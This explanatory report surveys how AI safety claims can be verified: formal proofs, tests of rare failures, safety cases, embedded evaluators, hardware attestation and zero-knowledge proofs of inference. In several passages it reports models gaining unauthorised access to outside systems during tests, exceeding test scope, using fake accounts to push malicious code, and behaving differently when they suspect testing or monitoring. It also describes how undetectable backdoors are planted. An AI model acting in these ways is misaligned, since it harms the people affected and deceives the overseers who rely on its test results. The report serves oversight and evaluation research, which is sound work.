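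These projects show how people can use an AI system's work without trusting the system. Nobody has to read the 43 million lines, because the kernel checks each step regardless of who wrote it. People must still check the statement of the theorem and the checking process itself.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows how proof checking can go wrong. The security company found that one of Lean's text functions had a mathematical definition that disagreed with its compiled code. For the same input, the definition gave an empty text and the code gave a non-empty one. Together these implied that an empty text is not empty, a contradiction from which anything can be proved, including Fermat's theorem in a few lines. The kernel was not at fault. The false proof worked only because it relied on Lean's compiler being correct, an extra assumption that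 Lean lists on request. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard assumptions. Lean's developers fixed the fault within five days, but a user who checked only that the proof had passed would have been fooled.

An error in the statement is harder to catch because no program can check whether it matches what its author meant. Suppose an engineer asks for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and an AI system could prove that it does. The engineer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Anthropic could compare its one-line statement of Fermat's theorem with the version in Lean's main public library, but no library has the correct statement of "this agent does not harm its users".

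Ammann expects this shift, and writes that "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Part of the programme therefore aims to help people write specifications and find gaps in them, for example by showing them unexpected cases that a draft would permit. People also have to agree on what to specify. For example, the people who depend on a power grid should decide how much risk is acceptable.

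Proofs that take less work to produce help most with software, including AI-written software. An agent could deliver a payment program with a proof that it never sends the same payment twice, and the customer could check the proof without knowing anything about the agent. Proofs about the agent itself remain far harder. The Fermat agents followed a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument, but no one has even an informal argument that a particular language model will never assist a fraudster. This may change, because AI systems also prove new theorems, and Anthropic reports that Claude wrote many of its recent results in formal language while proving them. But someone would first have to define assisting a fraudster precisely enough to state a theorem about it.

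### Does undecidability rule out control?

Some researchers argue that no advance in proof-writing could be enough. They rely mainly on a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953, which concerns any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The theorem shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

No checker can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do harm. To see why, suppose such a checker existed. For any harmless program Q, we could write a new program that runs Q and then, if Q finishes, does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when Q finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such Q eventually finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use this kind of reasoning in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*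 to argue that no procedure can guarantee the containment of a superintelligent system.

Rice's theorem concerns a checker that must give the right answer for every program. An overseer can instead refuse to run anything whose safety nobody has proved. It would reject some harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, as long as the proofs and their assumptions were correct. Developers can also write a program with its proof in mind, as the designers of seL4 did, and the theorem doesn't prevent anyone from verifying that program.

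Time limits also change the problem, because a checker can always find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that many steps. For the same reason, any question about a single answer from a language model with a limited context is decidable in principle. The obstacle is that there are so many possible inputs that checking them all would take too much computation. An agent that can store unlimited notes and run its own code is closer to the general programs in Rice's theorem, though its operator can limit its memory and running time.

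This reply rebuts the claim that control is impossible, but it gives little reassurance about today's language models. Nobody designed their weights to make proofs easy, and an overseer who demanded a proof of good behaviour would have to reject all of them. The argument supports designing systems for verification from the start, or strictly limiting what an unverified model can do. For example, a simple program that blocks payments above a certain amount can be proved correct even if the model requesting the payments cannot.

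### Flaws that nobody can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that someone hired to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can plant a hidden flaw in it. The classifier behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but the trainer can change its decision by slightly altering the input. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can tell the flawed classifier from an honestly trained one.

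The result applies to any model if the customer can only send inputs and look at the outputs. If she also has the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain training methods, which are much simpler than those used for modern language models. No one has proved that a flaw in a large language model could be hidden equally well from someone with full access.

Where the theorem applies, it also limits verifiers. An efficient verifier that approved honestly trained classifiers and rejected flawed ones would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out. An efficient, sound verifier must therefore return "unknown" for nearly all the honestly trained ones too. One way around this is to collect evidence about how the model was trained, since planting the flaw requires tampering with the training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes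 such flaws from those planted by corrupting training data.

It is sometimes possible to remove a flaw without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this using knowledge about the correct answers that doesn't come from the model. Suppose a model is meant to multiply by 3 but answers 100 for one secret input, 7. A user who needs the answer for 7 picks a random number, say 12, and asks about 19 (7 + 12) and 12. The model answers 57 and 36, and the difference, 21, is correct. She never asks about 7, and random questions are unlikely to hit the flaw, so she doesn't need to know where it is or whether it exists.

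The method works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern, such as a straight line or a polynomial, as they do in many scientific and engineering calculations. Contract summaries follow no such pattern, and no one knows how to recover a trustworthy summary by combining the answers to random questions.

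## How far can tests and outside audits support a safety claim?

When nobody can prove a claim about a model, its developer has to rely on tests. A behavioural test gives the model an input and judges what it does, without looking at its activations. A single test can show that a failure is possible, for example that a customer-service agent can reveal another customer's address. Showing that a failure is rare takes far more testing.

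### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a model fails in a fraction p of its uses, and a tester runs n independent trials that resemble those uses. The chance that she sees no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn) when p is small. If she sees none, she can rule out, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. Setting e^(−pn) = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the failure rate is at most about 3/n. With 100 trials, the bound is 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 trials without a failure.

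A model with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 could fail 100 times a day if it is used a million times a day. Ruling out more than one failure a day with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. If one of n trials fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a tester would need some 47,000 trials to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000.

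The formula holds only if the grader detects every failure and the trials are independent. If the grader misses half the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n. If the 30,000 trials are 1,000 questions in 30 wordings each, and the model responds the same way to every wording of a question, they count as only 1,000 trials and the bound is 0.3%.

Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. If all the tests are in English and 2% of users write in Korean, the model could fail every one of those users, 20,000 times a day, without a single failure in testing.

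A measured failure rate depends on which situations are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases of similar or greater severity and found none, so the four known cases amount to about one per 120 million transcripts. But most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic had earlier searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three of the four cases, or about one per 47,000.

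The rate was far higher in a test that the AI Security Institute ran on Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. These figures concern different models and different conduct, so they are not estimates of the same rate. But a company that quoted only the first figure would give a very misleading impression of Claude Mythos 5.

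Anthropic's earlier search missed the fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts. A search that finds no further failures gives less reassurance the more records it leaves out.

### When the model suspects a test

A tester who knows that a test lacks Korean questions can add them, but it is harder to correct for a model that can distinguish tests from real use, as Anthropic found with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In December 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

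In the worst case, the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test only because it suspects one, so only the 4% of trials in which it suspects nothing are informative. Of 30,000 trials without a failure, 1,200 would then count. The upper bound on the failure rate when the model suspects nothing would be 3/1,200, or 1 in 400, which allows up to 2,500 failures a day over a million daily uses in which it suspects nothing. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 again would take 750,000 trials without a failure.

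The real situation is probably better than this. A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and it may act no differently even when it suspects a test. It may also have the same suspicion during real work, in which case the trials where it suspects a test do resemble real use. But the worst case can't be dismissed. According to 凤凰网, the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored.

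A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens a good result as evidence more than a bad one. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the July test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions affected were simulated. It also frequently took harmful actions that, when asked directly, it said would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Excusing every such failure would mean assuming that the model is always right about whether a situation is real.

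Newer models behaved better in this investigation, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. Training may have improved the models, or the models may be more aware of being tested. Either would produce the same good results, so more tests of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right, though evidence from the models' activations might.

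### Can behaviour rule out a hidden objective?

In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu generalize this problem. Suppose a model secretly pursues a goal (a hidden objective) but suppresses it whenever it might be under test. Its test record is then identical to that of a model with no such goal. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests, however well designed, cannot verify that a hidden objective is absent.

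They consider behavioural testing sufficient for showing that a model has some capability, or for setting bounds on bias and on errors from specified disturbances. They criticise what they call fragile assurance. A safety claim is fragile, even if it is true, when an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim.

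The paper also compares what governments ask for with what outsiders can check. It ranks access on five levels, from a model's behaviour, through its documentation, to its weights and beyond. For each of 21 laws, standards and other frameworks, it estimates the level of access needed for the required evidence and the level that independent evaluators routinely had in 2024 and 2025. It calls the difference the audit gap. All seven of the frameworks it examines most closely had such a gap.

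The central argument is easier to assess with probabilities. Say an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that a model without one would certainly pass the tests. What she should believe after a pass depends on how often a model with a hidden objective would also pass:

| Chance that a model with a hidden objective passes | Probability of a hidden objective after a pass |
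|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

The tests provide no evidence in the top row, as Seth and Sankarapu claim, but strong evidence in the bottom row. So their argument holds completely only for a model that hides perfectly. For any other model, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on the evaluator's reasons for thinking that the model would have slipped up if it were hiding something. Those reasons mostly concern the model's abilities, such as whether it can work out a long plan without writing any of it down. The same results are therefore stronger evidence for a weak model than for a strong one. If "cannot verify" means that tests provide no evidence, it is too strong a claim about today's models, but the evidence gets weaker as models improve.

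As a remedy, Seth and Sankarapu propose adding three kinds of internal evidence to the testing that companies already allow before release: linear probes, experiments that alter a model's activations to see what changes, and comparisons of the model before and after training. They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But probes need labelled examples, and no one has labelled examples of an objective that nobody suspects, so probes cannot rule out such an objective either.

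Seth and Sankarapu also cite the contest to find a model's planted goal, but the successful teams could search the training data as well as the model's internals. The contest is therefore better evidence for giving auditors more access of every kind than for interpretability in particular. They concede that interpretability is not mature enough to close the gap alone, and they ask only for a pilot scheme. That is reasonable because evidence from a model's internals and evidence from its behaviour can fail in different ways. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggested an awareness of being tested that did not appear in its written output.

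### How a safety case works

A developer needs some way to combine test results, probe readings and records of real use. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain its three parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot help a novice build a weapon". Evidence consists of test results and other established facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim, often through smaller claims.

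Aircraft engineers can start from a specification, list the ways each part can fail, and argue that the design handles all of them. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and often have no agreed right answer to test it against. Many businesses also use another company's model. If that company updates the model without notice, the business's safety case no longer describes the system it is running.

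Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, sketched how developers could use the method to argue that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Two years later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) made a full-scale argument of this type. It rests the conclusion that the risk from misaligned models is low on eight claims, which in simplified form are:

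1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about is low.
3. Severe misalignment that is present everywhere but still unknown is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe, unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.
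6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown misalignment that is present everywhere.
7. Anthropic's analysis of possible threats is sufficient.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

Anthropic bases the third claim on four kinds of evidence. It argues that its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests on the current ones each suggest such misalignment is unlikely, and that its experiments with deliberately adversarial training and the way it trained the current models each suggest it is somewhat unlikely. Anthropic concludes from all four together that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

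How strongly several lines of evidence support a safety claim depends on how independent they are. Suppose the odds that a model is misaligned start at even, and each line of evidence cuts them to a third. Four independent lines would bring the odds down to 1 to 81, a probability of about 1%. If all four had the same flaw and together provided no more information than one, the odds would be 1 to 3, or 25%. Models' awareness that they are being tested could be such a flaw, since it might have made both the earlier and the current models look better than they are. Anthropic lists the possibility that this awareness is more common than it believes as a limitation of its argument.

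The numbered claims make it easier for reviewers to show exactly where they disagree. For example, a reviewer who thinks the safeguards are weak can reject the fifth claim and work out how much of the conclusion still holds.

### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading AI models, reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026.

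They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

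METR's agreement with the eight claims rests largely on what the models cannot do. That is a respectable basis for a safety case, but it stops holding as models improve, and the limits of a model's abilities are hard to establish. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. METR still judged, without a measured limit, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in an open-ended research task and sometimes misread detailed instructions. METR also relied on past trends and some information from Anthropic.

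METR had previously agreed with a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

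A similar gap appeared in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Each time, an outside reviewer who only endorsed or rejected the final verdict would have left out the most useful finding.

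### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research studies whether models covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this access is not enough. First, some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company uses the model internally, as in the Hugging Face incident. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. Third, the finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

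In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

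The table compares three of these arrangements. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describe the one at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of those at OpenAI.

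| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems | A handful of models with their raw written reasoning, and selected alignment tests |
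| The company's control over publication | No veto, but it can require limited redactions | It can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | It can request redactions of non-public information, and bars results about internal-only models |
| What the evaluator may reveal about these limits | Whether the company redacted anything, and whether a finding depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how restrictions affected the conclusions |

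OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. Apollo Research cannot publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

METR's work at OpenAI will begin with the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and METR will set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the internals of OpenAI's models. Its study is close to the pilot that Seth and Sankarapu wanted, but it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

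Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The bar on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction, because the Hugging Face incident involved such a model. Transluce will still give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company, but the public will not see them.

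Anthropic's terms are better for the evaluator, but an evaluator with deeper access may have to keep more of its reasoning secret. Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review under older terms that would have let Anthropic block it entirely, though Anthropic removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed a few weeks later and drew on extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions freely and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

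Readers of that assessment must take METR's word instead of Anthropic's. The conclusion therefore remains what Seth and Sankarapu call fragile for everyone who cannot repeat the analysis. Cryptographic methods might let outsiders check some facts without learning the secrets, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

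### What independence requires

If the public has to trust the evaluator, it matters who the evaluator depends on. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides the computing power and offices. Goodfire reportedly turned down a sale to OpenAI for more than $5 billion, but its position is more awkward, because a company that might later be for sale has a reason to stay on good terms with potential buyers.

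An auditor's independence can be in doubt for reasons other than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR on these grounds. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and says it has no authority that Anthropic could not take away.

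METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate at a time when Anthropic could have stopped publication, which is some evidence against the claim about independence. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because readers cannot know whether a company with a veto has used it to block a harsher review. The newer terms are an improvement because they let METR publish a harsh review and disclose that Anthropic has cut something from it.

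Embedded evaluators have less authority than the bank supervisors to whom Amodei compared them. Regulators place those supervisors inside banks, and a bank cannot send them home, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators and can stop inviting them. OpenAI's pilots also have end dates, and Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027. An evaluator in that position has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, even if nobody at the company applies pressure. It would be more independent if someone other than the company chose it, paid it and decided when it had to leave.

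Outside audits are harder to rely on when few organisations can do them. METR now works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a mistake in its methods could affect judgements about two of the leading developers at once. More evaluators would help only if they had the expertise. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face is discussing a role as an evaluator at Anthropic, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

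Even a fully independent evaluator needs a definite claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature, because companies do not make standard safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A financial auditor has accounting rules to apply, but METR had to decide for itself what "low" risk means and how much evidence it needs.

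Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around claims that a developer makes and an evaluator tries to verify or falsify. The OpenAI pilot will try this with four claims about subversion, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions: that training did not reward it, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. An evaluator could refute the third claim with one well-documented case from the company's logs, but confirming it would require complete logs and a reliable way to search them.

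## How can a developer prove a claim without revealing the model?

A developer can use cryptography or protected hardware to prove some narrow claims without revealing a model's weights, such as that a particular model got a certain score or wrote a certain reply. For these claims, outsiders don't have to trust the report of an evaluator who works inside the company and learns its secrets.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) wanted developers to move from ethics principles to "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to support or refute them. They made ten recommendations in three groups. For institutions, they recommended outside audits, red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its faults), rewards for people who report flaws, and sharing information about incidents. For software, they recommended audit trails, interpretability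 and methods that protect private data. For hardware, they recommended secure chips, precise measurement of computing power, and public funding for computing power so that academics could check companies' results.

Progress since then has been uneven. Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, Anthropic uses interpretability tools in its monitors, and US state laws require incident reports. Audit trails are still incomplete. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* points out that Amazon Bedrock, a service that gives businesses access to AI models, logs requests only if the customer turns logging on. Brundage and colleagues also complained that secure enclaves, isolated areas that the rest of a computer cannot read, existed on ordinary processors but not on specialised AI chips. NVIDIA has since built a similar protection into its H100 chip. Tools for measuring computing power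 are further behind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists on-chip metering among the mechanisms that are not yet as good as regulators would need.

### A signed test score

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) combines hashes and attestation so that a user can check that the model answering her is the one an auditor tested.

A developer can commit itself to one model without showing it to anyone by publishing a hash of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, called a hash, which is often 256 binary digits long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash under a good hash function.

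Attestation is a signed statement by hardware or software about which program or model it is running. In hardware attestation, a chip holds a secret signing key that its maker designed to be impossible to extract. When a protected area of the computer starts up, the chip hashes the software loaded there and signs the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

Suppose a developer has a secret model and an auditor has 500 secret questions:

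1. The developer publishes the hash of the weights. The auditor publishes the hashes of the test program and the questions.
2. A computer starts a protected area from publicly available software. The area creates a new pair of encryption keys, and the chip signs the software's hash together with the new public key. Developer and auditor both check the signature and compare the hash with that of the public software.
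3. The developer encrypts the weights and the auditor encrypts the test, so that only the protected area can read them. Neither sees the other's files, and nor does the owner of the computer.
4. The protected area decrypts the files, hashes them again, runs the test and outputs one overall score. The chip signs a statement containing the score and the hashes of the weights, program and questions, which goes into a public log.
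5. Later, a user connects to a protected area that serves the model. This area stops if the hash of its weights differs from the one in the log. Otherwise it answers her question and adds a signature that links the model's hash, the question, the answer and the score.

The hash no longer matches if the developer swaps in a cheaper model or accidentally releases the wrong version. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court to prove that the model driving at the time of an accident had been audited.

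Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a model with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors in Amazon's data centres. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU). Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, or about 48 times as much. The cost ratio of 21.7 in the paper's summary compares a GPU with an unprotected ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to about five times on GPUs with built-in protection.

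Limited memory also required compressing the weights. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model. The hardware can certify that a compressed model came from a particular full model. But the two may behave differently, as they did on this test, so an audit of one is weaker evidence about the other.

Companies now use attestation mainly to protect customers' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a system in which only servers that prove they are trustworthy can read the data. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI is testing private inference too, and that several smaller providers already sell it.

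### What the signature leaves open

The signature in step 4 proves that the weights with this hash got this score on these questions, but not that the questions were good. If an auditor tested for dangerous knowledge of biology with questions from a school quiz, the signature would still be valid. Even with good questions, the test has its usual limits, such as the small number of trials and the chance that the model recognises it as a test. The score may also no longer be relevant if a customer later gives the model tools that it did not have in the test.

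Keeping the test questions secret stops the developer from training on them, but it also means the public can't judge them. Schnabl and colleagues have the auditor agree on the test with a regulator, so the public still has to place some trust in both.

Everyone must also trust the chip. Researchers have broken into chips' protected areas, for example by measuring a chip's timing or interfering with its memory. According to noze, NVIDIA's paper on the H100's protection puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" outside its scope. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the signature it trusts most. This makes a false score harder to pass off but puts the weights at greater risk, because breaking any one of the chips would expose them.

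Protected hardware is also only one part of a service. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for attempts to use them. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, then disconnected three providers, one of which, Miller notes, apparently runs models only in protected hardware. A certificate shows which code is running, but somebody still has to check that code for leaks.

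### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that a statement is true, and it reveals nothing else. A developer who has published a cryptographic commitment to a language model can use one to prove that the model produced a certain text. The person checking the proof doesn't need the weights or a trusted chip.

Such a proof would be useless if checking it took as much work as running the model. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying tables of numbers, and a simple trick can check a product with less work than repeating the multiplication. Suppose a server multiplies table A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by table B, with rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and returns a product C with rows (4, 4) and (10, 9). The last number should be 8. The checker picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and compares A(Br) with Cr. The first is (12, 26) and the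 second is (12, 28), so C is wrong.

For tables with 4,000 rows and columns, ordinary multiplication takes 64 billion individual multiplications and the check takes 48 million. The server must not know r in advance. With r = (1, 0), the false product would have passed, because the error is in the second column.

Proof systems extend this idea to a whole network. The server commits to all the intermediate numbers, then hashes the commitments to produce the random challenges, so it can't choose convenient ones. For steps other than multiplication and addition, the proof shows that each result appears in a fixed table. A zero-knowledge version also masks the numbers it reveals, so they give away nothing about the weights.

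These systems calculate with remainders after division by a fixed prime number, which a dishonest server could exploit. If the prime is 7, then 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so the server could claim that the product is 1. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by proving limits on the size of every quantity, so that none can wrap around its prime of about 2.1 billion.

Rounding causes another difficulty. On a computer that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so the same model can give slightly different results. Proof systems avoid this by replacing the model with a version that uses whole numbers and fixed rounding rules.

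The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a company would have to serve that version to its customers. In one test, Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B had a different most likely token from the ordinary model at 13.7% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer models scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the ordinary models on standard benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype built with outside cryptographers. The table compares it with Sable and with an older system, zkLLM. The FlashProve figures come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and the zkLLM measurements come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

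| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters in the tested model | 7 billion | 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds per inference | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 92.5 seconds per 4,096 tokens |
| Size of the proof | 0.2 MB | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17–21 seconds | 19 seconds |
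| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

FlashProve needs about 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its own whole-number model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. Few companies would pay that for every request, but it is affordable for an audit. Proving 30,000 test answers of 4,096 tokens each, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 if none fails, would cost about $1,900. Sable would suit only a model with public weights, because its proofs leak information. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model.

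FlashProve hides the weights but proves less about each reply. By default, a proof covers only one token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser test. If a provider cuts a reply short, the shortened reply still passes. This account comes from Solberg, who works for a company with a competing system, but the limits he describes are specific enough to check against the code, which Anthropic has published.

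Proof systems can have bugs too. FlashProve uses the proof language Lean to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. Its slow reference checker, also written in Lean, agreed with the fast checker on every test proof. But FlashProve does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A bug in that program can't make a sound checker accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights.

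Proofs for long texts are still slow. Sable needed 253 seconds for four separate texts of 4,096 tokens, but 398 seconds for one text of 16,384, because the computation for each token uses all the earlier ones. An agent's working record can be much longer than that.

### Re-running a sample

A company that has the weights can check past computations by repeating some of them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes this to catch intruders who smuggle weights out by hiding them in a model's replies. The main server logs every input and output, along with the model version, the code version and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices). An isolated server repeats a random selection of the logged computations and looks for differences in the outputs.

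If 1% of replies are false, checking 300 at random will find at least one false reply 95% of the time. Repeating one reply in every hundred to check it adds only about 1% to the computation. But rounding can make a repeat differ slightly from a genuine original, so the checker has to allow small differences, and an intruder could try to keep false replies within that margin.

Outsiders would still have to trust whoever runs the second server. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a proof they can check. The provider records the model's intermediate numbers in a Merkle tree by hashing each item, then hashing the hashes in pairs until one remains. That last hash commits the provider to every item in the tree. The provider can then prove that one of a million items belongs to the tree by revealing only that item and 20 hashes.

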